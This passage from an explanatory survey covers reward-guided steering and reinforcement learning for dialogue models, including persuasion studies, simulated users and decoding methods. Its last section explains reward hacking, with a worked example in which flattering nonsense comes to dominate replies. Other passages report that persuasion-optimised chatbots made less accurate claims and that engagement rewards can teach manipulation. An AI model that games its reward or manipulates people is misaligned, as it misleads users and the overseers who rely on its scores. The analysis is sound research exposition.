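| Director | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| Director, other outputs pushed toward 0.5 | 93.3% | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.24 |

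Director did far better on safety but only slightly better at avoiding contradictions. In ordinary conversation, its replies shared about as many words with human replies as the base model's did. Director was also much faster than FUDGE and PACER.

The main weakness of choosing among finished replies is that all of them may be bad, as the reranker's score illustrates. The reply it chose failed the safety test for about a quarter of the prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the reranker used the same safety classifier that judged the results. If so, none of its candidates for those prompts would have passed.

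People were stricter than the classifier. In a sample of 150 exchanges, they judged 107 of Director's replies safe (71%) and 54 of the base model's (36%). They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the base model's 17 times, with 66 ties. Director was therefore safer than the base model, but more than a quarter of its replies to toxic comments were still unsafe. The test comments also came from the same source as some of the training data, which made the test easier than one with a new kind of hostility. Director often apologised or tried to calm the other speaker, and Arora and colleagues note that such replies could be generic or less on topic.

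When a program can check the goal, the labels take almost no effort to produce. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 write text, automatically marked every token that belonged to a repeated phrase, and trained Director on those marks. A combined measure of repetition fell from 75 to about 21. Some of the drop came from shorter output, which has less room for repetition. When Director had to write about as much as the original model, the figure was 36.

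Director requires retraining the shared network, so it gives up one advantage of steering during decoding. Freezing the language model and training only the second output layer lowered the safety score from 90.3% to 77.5%. But retraining made the language model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers who can access a model only through an interface can't use this method.

### Learning what to put before the message

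Such developers can still change what the model reads. In *Few-shot Prompting Toward Controllable Response Generation*, Su, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to write a short prompt, which they placed in front of the user's message. The dialogue model then replied to the combined text as usual.

The prompt writer started as a copy of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions. It received the user's message and a goal, such as "joy" or "sports". For each prompt it wrote, the researchers collected the dialogue model's reply and computed a reward. For an emotion, the reward was the probability a classifier gave to that emotion. For a topic, it depended on how often the reply used words from a list, such as "coach" and "baseball" for sports. PPO then adjusted the prompt writer to raise the reward. The researchers needed only the text of the reply, without access to the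 dialogue model's parameters or probabilities.

They steered DialoGPT itself, Blenderbot and GPT-3. For GPT-3 they used Ada, the fastest version available, rather than the better-known 175-billion-parameter model. Because of the cost, they tested it on only one emotion (pride) and one topic (office).

To see whether a prompt writer could handle goals it had not been trained on, they also trained one on 95 topics or 21 emotions, eight at a time, and tested it on 22 other topics or 6 other emotions. The table gives the results for Blenderbot. Coherence is another model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the reply fits the user's message.

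| Prompt | Emotion reward | Coherence | Topic reward | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.877 | 0.007 | 0.877 |
| Handwritten (better of two) | 0.158 | 0.851 | 0.017 | 0.866 |
| Prompt writer, no training on the new goal | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.061 | 0.647 |
| Prompt writer, 10 samples of the new goal | 0.147 | 0.823 | 0.112 | 0.570 |
| Prompt writer, 500 samples of the new goal | 0.288 | 0.809 | 0.227 | 0.482 |
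| No practice on other goals, 500 samples | 0.312 | 0.752 | 0.100 | 0.671 |

Training on some topics carried over to new ones. Without any training on the new topic, the prompt-writing model earned nearly nine times the reward of an unprompted Blenderbot, while handwritten prompts barely helped. For emotions, with both Blenderbot and DialoGPT, a handwritten instruction to fill the response with the emotion worked better than the prompt-writing model did after ten samples. After 500 samples, the prompt-writing model beat the handwritten prompts, but earlier training on other emotions no longer gave it an advantage.

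The new topics, such as "animal", "vegetables" and "shoes", were also fairly close to training topics such as "mammal", "food" and "clothes". Steering would probably work less well toward a goal unlike any in training.

The gains on topics came with a large drop in coherence, from 0.877 to 0.482 after 500 samples. Su and colleagues explain that a reply about a randomly chosen topic often has to ignore what the user said, whereas most messages allow a reply in more than one mood. The reward counted words from the list whether or not they made sense in the conversation, so it did not discourage such replies.

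The results on GPT-3 were mixed. For the office topic, the reward was 0.10 with no prompt, 0.22 with the prompt writer before specific training, and 0.54 after training on 500 samples. For pride, it was 0.04 with no prompt, 0.01 with the prompt writer both before specific training and after ten samples, and 0.79 after 500. By then coherence had fallen from 0.76 to 0.42 and the replies had become much more alike, so the prompt writer may have found a few stock phrases that the emotion classifier scored highly.

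### Why unfinished text is hard to score

Token-level steering depends on scores for half-written replies, but most reward models learn only from finished ones. From each pair that an annotator has compared, the reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(other reply)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This loss gets smaller as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. It contains no term for the first five words of either reply. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore minimise the loss while giving unfinished text any scores at all.

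In their example, the reward model gives the right score to every finished reply and zero to everything unfinished. It would rank complete replies perfectly, so it would work well for best-of-n sampling. But in token-level steering, every candidate would get the same score until the last token, so the base model would write nearly the whole reply without steering.

The reward model was trained on complete replies, but the steering program gives it partial ones to score. This is a distribution shift even when the user's prompt is familiar. One method, ARGS, uses an ordinary reward model in this way.

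The proof shows only what can happen. A real network tends to give similar scores to similar texts, so a nearly finished reply will often get a sensible score. In the researchers' own test on summarising Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. Scores for early fragments are more doubtful, and the early tokens set the reply's direction.

To fix this, they train the reward model on fragments too. For a random sample of lengths, they cut both replies in a pair to the same length and train the model to score the beginning of the preferred reply higher. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, since a reply with a good beginning may lose because of its last sentence. With enough data, these errors should average out. The difference between two fragments' scores then reflects how likely the first is to belong to the preferred reply.

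In the summarisation test, this raised the average reward to 2.36, close to the 2.41 from retraining the model with PPO. GPT-4 picked the new summaries over those from ARGS 73% of the time.

In dialogue the benefit was much smaller. The researchers steered Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic's dataset of requests for helpful and harmless replies. The average reward was −1.42 without steering, −0.97 with ARGS and −0.88 with the remedy. The difference between ARGS and the remedy is well within the margin of error. GPT-4 preferred the remedy's replies in 49% of cases and those from ARGS in 40%, and rated the other 11% as ties. Best-of-10 sampling did far better than either, with an average reward of 0.17.

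This method takes less computation than best-of-10. The reward model was about twenty times smaller than Llama-2-7B, so scoring ten candidates at every step added about 47% to the computation, compared with 900% for best-of-10. The saving shrinks with a smaller dialogue model. With GPT-2 Large, the same procedure added 430%.

Even perfect scores of this kind would not reproduce the exact solution from the first section. Finding the right probability for the next token requires adding up the probabilities of all the finished replies that could follow it, and the number of those replies grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues accept a different target to keep decoding fast.

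*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes instead to score a fragment by the reward of its best possible completion. The paper adds a training constraint that ties each fragment's score to the scores of its possible next steps, so the program never has to search all the completions. This score does not account for how likely the base model is to write the best completion, so an opening could score highly because of an ending that the model would almost never reach without further steering.

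### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

If scoring fragments takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, it makes sense to score them less often. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervene only where the base model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. Earlier work had found that models tend to make errors at such points.

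They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p·log p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and with natural logarithms it is log k when k tokens are equally likely. For safety and helpfulness they set the threshold at 1.5, equivalent to about four and a half equally likely tokens. Entropy can be low at a point that matters a great deal for the goal. The three-token example above has an entropy of 1.03, so their program would not step in there, even though choosing "What" over "That" makes success eight times as likely.

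The method works on one segment at a time:

1. The base model writes until its uncertainty passes the threshold, and the reward model scores the segment.
2. The program computes the gradient of that score, which estimates how the score would change if a different token stood at the start of the segment. One calculation covers the whole vocabulary, so there is no need to try the tokens one by one.
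3. The program puts the most promising token at the start, and the base model writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next segment.

The researchers tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had its own training to follow instructions. Best-of-64 sampling used the same reward model.

| Test | No steering | Best-of-64 | Gradient-guided |
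|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, scored out of 10 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions in many subjects | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Both methods clearly improved on the unsteered model but differed little from each other. The researchers used only 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 from MMLU-Pro, so a lead of 1.5 percentage points is one or two questions in the first test and about three in the second. In direct comparisons of replies to the helpfulness prompts, Gemini chose the gradient-guided reply 45.3% of the time and the best-of-64 reply 44.7%. The lead was larger on harmful requests under attack. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters and a weaker reward model, both methods scored 8.11 for helpfulness.

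To find out what the gradient contributed, Lin and Zhang replaced the chosen tokens with ordinary samples from the base model. Accuracy fell by two points on ARC-Challenge and about one on MMLU-Pro. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore came from writing several versions of each segment and keeping the best, a smaller-scale form of best-of-n sampling.

Whether the gradient-guided method is faster than best-of-64 depends on the length of the reply. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, which call for long step-by-step answers, it took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. For 100 short helpfulness replies, it took 252 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. At about two and a half minutes per short reply, the gradient-guided method is too slow for a live conversation on the hardware used. The fastest method in the comparison, CARDS, which also works by segments but doesn't use gradients, took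 92 minutes.

Lin and Zhang also use an ordinary reward model to score incomplete replies, so the objection from Rashid and colleagues applies to their method too. They acknowledge this and cite earlier evidence that the scores are reliable when a segment is complete in meaning, and that cutting the text where uncertainty is high tends to produce such segments. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward model is still scoring an unfinished reply.

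### The gap between steering and its optimum

FUDGE-style scorers for a dialogue model usually learn from fragments of replies that the base model wrote without steering, so they learn to predict what will happen if the base model finishes the reply. During steering, however, the steered model finishes it, and usually does better than the base model would. Steering also produces openings that were rare in the scorer's training data.

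In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main reason why token-level steering falls short of its theoretical optimum. An ideal scorer would predict the reward a partial reply would earn if the optimal policy wrote the rest of it. Nobody can train such a scorer directly, because collecting replies from the optimal policy would require already having that policy.

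The scorer that steers replies is trained in rounds. First, the base model writes four replies to each training prompt. A reward model scores the finished replies, and the scorer, which has 1 billion parameters, learns to predict those scores from every prefix of a reply. The program then uses the scorer to steer the base model, collects the improved replies, and trains the scorer again on them. Each round brings the training data closer to the partial replies the scorer will score in use. The base model's parameters never change.

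For multi-turn dialogue, the researchers steered a Llama-3-8B model they had trained on human-preferred replies. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of the unsteered model on 300 examples. In the table, DPO and IPO retrain the dialogue model itself on pairs of better and worse replies. VAS is another method that learns a scorer from the base model's replies.

| Method | Wins against the unsteered model | Training computation per batch (10¹⁵ operations) |
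|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 64.9% | 0.25 |
| VAS | 68.5% | 0.25 |
| Scorer trained in rounds | 77.5% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 72.5% | 4.00 |
| IPO | 66.6% | 4.00 |

The new scorer needed eight times the training computation of FUDGE and half that of DPO. It beats FUDGE by a wide margin and DPO by about five points, which is not much for 300 examples. The computation figures leave out the extra computation needed during every conversation.

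Under the exact solution, stronger steering would never lower the average reward. On summarisation, however, the reward for FUDGE, VAS and ARGS began to fall once the KL divergence passed about 0.4. The same reward model supplied the training scores and measured the results, so the fall came from the steering failing to raise its target reward, not from a misleading reward. The scorer trained in rounds kept its reward up at higher divergences, and reached about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, where the others stayed below 3.2.

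The second round helped more in dialogue than in summarisation. In a version of the method that keeps the most promising of several partial replies, it raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 in dialogue but only from 4.25 to 4.3 in summarisation. A third round in dialogue added very little. Liu, Li and colleagues don't measure how far the result remains from the optimum, and they explain only informally why the rounds should close that gap.

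They sped up decoding by consulting the scorer only once every few tokens. In dialogue, scoring every token took 4.4 times as long as scoring every fourth token, with no better results. One scorer could also serve several models. A scorer trained on replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved the rewards of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters about as much as it improved the original model's. Developers can therefore use one scorer for more than one chatbot, which makes the training easier to justify.

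Like the other token-level methods, this one chooses among tokens that are already likely under the base model, in this case the top 20. This helps keep the replies fluent, but the steering cannot find a good reply that is entirely unlike what the base model would normally write.

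## How is a model trained toward a goal several turns ahead?

Most of the rewards described so far score one reply at a time. That is enough for a goal such as asking more questions, but other goals depend on what the partner does several turns later. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses the example of a travel agent. A good agent finds out what the customer enjoys before recommending anything, but the language models of the time tended to make a plausible guess straight away. Standard RLHF encourages the guess because it rewards the best single reply to the latest message and gives a question no credit for the better recommendation it makes possible later.

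### Return and value

Reinforcement learning deals with delayed success by crediting each reply with the rewards that come after it. If rₜ is the reward at turn t, the return from that turn onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a persuasion task, every reward may be zero until the partner agrees.

Nobody knows the return until the conversation ends, so most methods estimate it in advance. The value V(s) is the average return that a policy can expect from context s. Q(s,a) is the average return if the policy gives reply a in that context and then carries on as usual. The two are connected by

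Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the context after the partner has answered and E is an average over the answers the partner might give. A program can therefore learn Q from its own estimate of V one turn later, without waiting for the end. Q is also what the first section's formula needs in place of R(x,y) when the goal depends on a partner.

Suppose half of a travel agent's customers want a beach, 30% want museums and 20% want mountains. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the customer accepts its recommendation. Recommending a beach immediately has a Q of 0.5. Asking for the customer's preference first earns nothing on that turn, but say it raises the chance of a correct recommendation on the next turn to 0.9. With γ = 0.95, asking has a Q of 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86, so it is the better move.

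That calculation assumes that every customer answers the question. If more than about 42% would leave instead, guessing immediately is better. The right strategy therefore depends on how real partners behave, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get information about that behavior.

### Persuading a partner in a fantasy game

Prabhumoye and colleagues gave their agent in the game LIGHT either one turn or three to make its partner perform a chosen action. To get realistic goals, they picked actions that the character in the partner's role had performed in recorded games between people. This makes the goals achievable, but it also means the partner may perform the action whatever the agent says.

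Training a whole language model on such a reward is slow and can make its output drift away from English. To avoid this, the researchers used the reward to train only a small network, and the agent chose what to say from about 111,000 sentences that human players had written.

A small network learns to steer the conversation in one of two designs. In the topic design, a program sorts the contexts in the training games into 200 groups, which correspond roughly to topics such as prayer, prices or asking a favour. The small network picks a topic, and a larger, fixed network finds a sentence that suits both the topic and the conversation. In the top-K design, a fixed network proposes the 200 sentences it rates as most likely given the goal, and the small network chooses among them. Both designs also learn to estimate the expected reward, and a choice becomes more probable when its reward exceeds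 that estimate.

One baseline said random sentences. Another, the inverse model, imitated what human players had said just before their partner performed a given action. The table shows how often each agent succeeded within three turns. "New" settings did not appear in the training games.

| Agent | Game action, familiar setting | Game action, new setting | Gesture, familiar setting | Gesture, new setting |
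|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 34.9% | 34.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Inverse model | 41.4% | 41.0% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| Top-K | 53.7% | 44.9% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Top-K, simpler network | 49.1% | 44.2% | 48.5% | 43.6% |
| Topic | 56.1% | 49.6% | 48.2% | 42.7% |

Random sentences achieve a third of the game actions, so an agent's lead over the baselines is more informative than its success rate. For game actions, the topic agent led the inverse model by 14.7 points in familiar settings and 8.6 points in new ones. The top-K agent's lead fell from 12.3 points to 3.9. The imitation baseline did almost as well in new settings as in familiar ones, which suggests that the extra skill learned from the reward was less general than the skill learned from people.

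Both main designs achieved 75.2% of the game actions in the training games. The topic agent's score fell by 19.1 points on new games in the same settings, and by only another 6.5 points in new settings. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe this as significant overfitting and suggest training on more varied goals. The same imitation model played the partner in training and testing. An unfamiliar partner might have been a harder test.

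The agents showed little sign of planning ahead. In familiar settings, a topic agent trained to succeed in one turn achieved 49.3% of the game actions when given three tries, compared with 56.1% for an agent trained on three turns. In new settings the gap was less than two points, and with the top-K design the one-turn agent did slightly better. When none of the available topics could achieve the goal on the first turn, the three-turn topic agent succeeded only 6.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the one-turn agent. Most of the three-turn agent's success came from goals it could have reached with one good sentence, and it took about five weeks to train instead of two.

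### Learning from recorded conversations

A model can play the partner in far more practice conversations than people can, running into the millions. People would also get mostly nonsense from the chatbot early in training, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training the chatbot on past conversations, which also lets developers test it before anyone talks to it.

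Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and let people talk to them about anything. After removing profanity and unusable messages, they had 45,179 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) describe the rewards in an earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Most depended on the user's reaction. The chatbot earned reward when the user expressed positive feelings, became more cheerful, wrote more words, stayed longer or laughed (a program counted each "ha"). It also earned reward for asking questions and for wording close in meaning to the user's.

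The method is a form of Q-learning that treats each token as a separate action. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of the next step by taking the highest Q-value among all 20,000 possible tokens, which favours tokens whose values the network has overestimated. If every token were really worth zero and the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would typically be about 4. A chatbot that learns by talking to people would try the overrated token and discover the mistake, but one trained offline can't. Each overestimate also feeds into the estimates for earlier tokens.

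The researchers used two remedies. They applied the KL penalty from the first section at each token, and they replaced the highest value with a soft average weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example above, the same random errors would raise that average by no more than about 0.5.

The second remedy makes the estimates pessimistic by running the value network several times with dropout and keeping the lowest estimate. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, so the estimates differ, and they tend to vary more where the network has seen less data. If a familiar token gets estimates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the program keeps 1.9, and if an unfamiliar token gets 0.5, 2.0 and 4.5, it keeps 0.5, even though the unfamiliar token has the higher average. Dropout is only an approximate measure of uncertainty, so it can miss an error that all the runs share.

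In the main trial, 80 crowdworkers talked to each chatbot for at least six turns and gave 600 ratings in total. The new offline method drew more positive responses and higher ratings than an existing one, but this doesn't show that the training improved the chatbot.

The 2019 trial, which had 90 crowdworkers and a smaller collection of conversations, showed more clearly which parts of the method helped. Raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35. Ordinary Q-learning scored 11.9, or 11.1 with the dropout estimate. With the KL penalty it scored 14.0, and with the soft average as well it scored 14.7. Most of the improvement came from staying close to the base model, and the dropout estimate had no visible benefit in the ratings. The trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the base model did, but got no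 better ratings for quality. Jaques and colleagues think the rewards didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### Choosing the reply before the words

Learning token by token also makes it hard to work out what deserves the credit. If a user laughs after a reply of 20 words, the method has to adjust 20 separate choices, most of which had nothing to do with the joke. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, moved part of the decision up to the level of the whole reply. Their base model first produces z, a list of numbers that represents the reply to come, and then writes the words to fit it. Training lowers the loss

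−(a · G · log p(z | context) + b · G · log π(words | z, context)),

where G is the return and a and b set how strongly the reward affects each level. When the return is high, both that kind of reply and those particular words become more likely.

The chatbot practised by talking to a fixed copy of itself, with only three turns each because longer conversations tended to wander off topic or degenerate. Five rewards encouraged cheerful wording, questions, similarity to the partner's message, avoiding repetition and avoiding toxicity. Unlike most of the rewards that Jaques and colleagues used, these depend mainly on what the chatbot itself writes, so it matters less that its practice partner isn't human.

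The hierarchical method did better than word-level training at avoiding repetition and matching the partner's message, both of which depend on the whole reply. It had no advantage in reducing toxicity or making the chatbot sound cheerful, presumably because those depend largely on single words. In one test, 100 crowdworkers rated the quality, fluency, diversity and relevance of chatbots trained on all five rewards, with a maximum total score of 28.

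| Model | Total rating | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline method from the 2019 study | 11.17 | 11.44 |
| Word-level training with self-play | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Base model | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Hierarchical method | 14.49 | 12.84 |

Only the hierarchical method beat the base model, and its lead of 0.22 points is tiny. The longer conversations are a somewhat better sign, since users could stop after three turns. The clearest success was on toxicity: 1.5% of the base model's replies to 10,000 test messages contained swearing, and training it to be less toxic cut that share by more than two thirds.

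The offline method scored much lower than the base model here, which fits the lack of improvement in the 2019 trial. This result doesn't make self-play better in general, because recorded conversations can show whether a person would laugh or leave, which the chatbot can't learn from talking to a copy of itself.

### Imagined conversations

Hong and colleagues generated all their training conversations with GPT-3.5. It first wrote descriptions of possible users, such as an indecisive traveller. It then wrote conversations between these users and an agent, following instructions about whether the agent should succeed or fail. Finally, it revised the conversations, mainly so that users didn't reveal their preferences before the agent asked. The failed conversations are useful because the model being trained has to learn which moves lead to success and which don't.

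An offline method then trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to estimate Q and V from these conversations. When the agent writes a reply, it chooses tokens with probability

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(k · (Q(s,a) − V(s))).

V(s) is the same for every token in a given context, so it has no effect. The formula is therefore the one from the first section, with Q as the reward and k in place of 1/β. Q works like a prefix scorer whose predictions extend to the end of the conversation, not just the end of the reply.

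Twelve people talked to this agent and to GPT-3.5, which was told to gather information before answering. One task was to explain a reinforcement learning concept at the right level, and the other was to recommend holiday activities. On the first task, average satisfaction out of 5 was 4.2 for the trained agent and 2.4 for GPT-3.5. On the second, it was 4.1 for the trained agent and 3.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often sent a long questionnaire, whereas the trained agent asked one simple question at a time. The sample is small, and current assistants are much stronger than GPT-3.5, but the agent did better than the far larger model that had written its training data.

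The researchers also trained two agents to imitate the same conversations, one using all of them and the other only the successful ones, to see what reinforcement learning added. The participants read conversations in which a user misunderstood an explanation or disliked a recommendation. For the teaching task, their average satisfaction was 3.7 with the reinforcement-learning agent, 1.8 with the agent that imitated all the conversations and 1.6 with the one that imitated only the successful ones. Hong and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can combine a useful move from one conversation with the ending of another, even if no conversation contains both.

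The researchers chose these situations because they expected imitation to fail there, and they played the difficult users themselves. They expected the two approaches to perform about equally well in ordinary conversations. The comparison is therefore good evidence that planning helps an agent recover from trouble, but it doesn't show how often an agent needs to do so.

### Persuading real people

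The largest test of a conversational reward on people concerns political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to one of 19 language models. The model had to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

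The researchers trained GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies in one study and 20 in another, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n sampling, with candidates scored by estimated value. The researchers also trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o for scale.

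| Change | Effect on opinion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting replies made the open models clearly more persuasive, while the effect of imitation was too small to distinguish from chance. The opinion shift produced by the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers can download a model of that size, so they can build a persuasive chatbot without access to a leading company's system.

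The reward model added only 0.63 points on average when used with models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, and it had no effect in one of the two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write candidate replies that are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They generated all the candidates for a reply from the same prompt, so the reward model might have had a larger effect if it had chosen among different argumentative strategies.

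The reward model scored replies only on persuasiveness, and accuracy fell, probably because it favoured replies with more factual claims. It added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. Across the project, conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive and less accurate. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase.

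Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, although the researchers measured this without the reward model. It is less clear how the results would carry over to daily life, since the participants were paid and most people have no reason to spend nine minutes discussing transport policy with a chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert human persuaders did, and they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The experiments compare AI systems with people, so they don't show how much a reward would add. They do support the idea that quantity of information matters, because human experts could, after coaching, match an AI limited to human writing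 speed and length.

### Multi-turn training since 2025

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward to choose among replies but left the models themselves unchanged. Other recent work trains the persuader directly, with a second language model playing the person being persuaded. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards each argument by the partner's agreement after its next reply minus its agreement before the argument. Over a conversation, these differences add up to the total change in agreement, apart from some rescaling, so in principle they describe the long-term goal. But training on whole conversations proved too difficult, and the researchers trained each argument for its immediate effect, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. A question that changes nothing now but prepares a better argument therefore earns no reward, just like the travel agent's question under standard RLHF.

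*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) keeps the several-turn objective but adds rewards along the way. It argues that a final yes or no is a poor training signal because it doesn't show whether the persuader understood the other side's concerns or was lucky. After each turn, the method, PROBE-RPO, asks the simulated partner questions outside the conversation and infers the partner's beliefs from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The persuader is rewarded for changing those beliefs. In the paper's experiments, this trained better persuaders than rewarding the outcome alone. Training requires a simulated partner because a human's probabilities can't be read, but the trained persuader can talk to anyone.

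Companies can measure such goals on their own users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed from Llama 3.1. The developers trained reward models to estimate how engaging a chatbot would be, used them in reinforcement learning, and tested new versions on users for seven days at a time. Seven of the eight versions they deployed raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Since the developers also changed the training data and used imitation learning, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the reward. Higher engagement also doesn't mean users were better off, and rewards based on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate people.

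Training on simulated conversations can improve real outcomes without reinforcement learning. In *MADS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models act out marketing conversations with customers of different personalities, then trained smaller models on the results. In Baidu's marketing, the share of users who converted rose from 1.83% to 2.24%, a relative increase of 22% but only about four more conversions per thousand users.

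### How realistic the simulated partners are

Simulated users are often easier to deal with than real ones. When Hong and colleagues tested their travel agents on 50 users simulated by GPT-3.5, the trained agent eventually found the right activity for 86% of them and the prompted GPT-3.5 for 82%, a difference of two users. A real person who isn't sure gives vague answers, but the simulated users usually said plainly what they liked, so even an agent that asked poor questions could succeed.

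More recent simulators have a similar weakness. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated conversations with about a thousand real ones from 16 kinds of chatbot application. They found that simulated users tended to leave out the friction that real users bring, which could make test results too optimistic. Training with such simulated users would distort the value estimates. If the simulated customers always answer, the travel agent in the earlier example will learn that asking first is always right, even if half of its real customers would leave.

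Telling a simulated user to be difficult doesn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) instructed GPT-4o to resist requests for a charity donation, but the model's replies became biased and repetitive, so the instruction was dropped. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists bias, gradual changes in behaviour and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt as known problems with simulated users, and tries to limit them by giving each user an agenda to follow. Designers also decide how often difficult behaviour should occur. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), which trains customer-service agents for airlines and shops, the simulated customer can change its mind or withhold information, but its instructions mark both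 as rare.

The alternative is to train the simulator on real conversations. This seems to make a substantial difference, since *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents scored significantly worse once the simulated users had learned to write more realistically. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses such a simulator for both training and testing. The simulator learns from human conversations and from tasks that score how well it imitates people, then stays fixed while the agent trains with it. The agent may still find strategies that nobody used in the recorded conversations, and the simulator's training data contains no direct evidence of how people would respond to them. Jaques and colleagues faced the same problem with tokens missing from their data.

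## What happens when the model exploits errors in the reward?

Every reward model gives some replies the wrong score. Steering makes high-scoring replies more frequent whether or not the scores are right, so an error that hardly mattered in the base model can dominate the chatbot's behaviour. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. Over-optimisation means steering so hard toward the score that the replies get worse.

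### Rare replies with wrong scores

In the first section, the Lisbon chatbot had a fourth possible reply, which was flattering nonsense. The base model writes it one time in a thousand, and a faulty reward model scores it 8. Suppose the true value of this reply is 0 and the scores of the other three are correct. The table shows the effect of lowering β, which makes the steering stronger.

| β | KL divergence | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average true reward |
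|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 4% | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 12% | 1.69 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 58% | 5.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 7.99 | 0.00 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but the true reward peaks and then falls below its starting point. At β = 1, the nonsense reply's unnormalized weight is its base probability of 0.001 times e⁸ ≈ 2,981, or 2.98, which exceeds the other three replies' combined weight of 2.15.

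A developer who checked this reward model on the base model's replies would see almost nothing wrong. Its scores on those replies correlate with the true reward at 0.93, and the error raises the average score by only 0.008. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three replies. The scores correlate positively with true acceptability, but the worst reply, which the base model writes 2% of the time, gets the highest score.

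An error of the same size on a common reply would do even more damage, but it would be easy to find because the reply would appear in any sample. Rare replies matter most because there are so many of them and the reward model was trained on so few. Greater rarity also does surprisingly little to prevent exploitation. A reply with base probability p gains about as much weight as all the other replies together if its score is roughly β·log(1/p) above theirs. At β = 1, that gap is 6.9 for a reply the base model writes once in a thousand times and 13.8 for one it writes once in a million.

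### Blenderbot trained against automatic metrics

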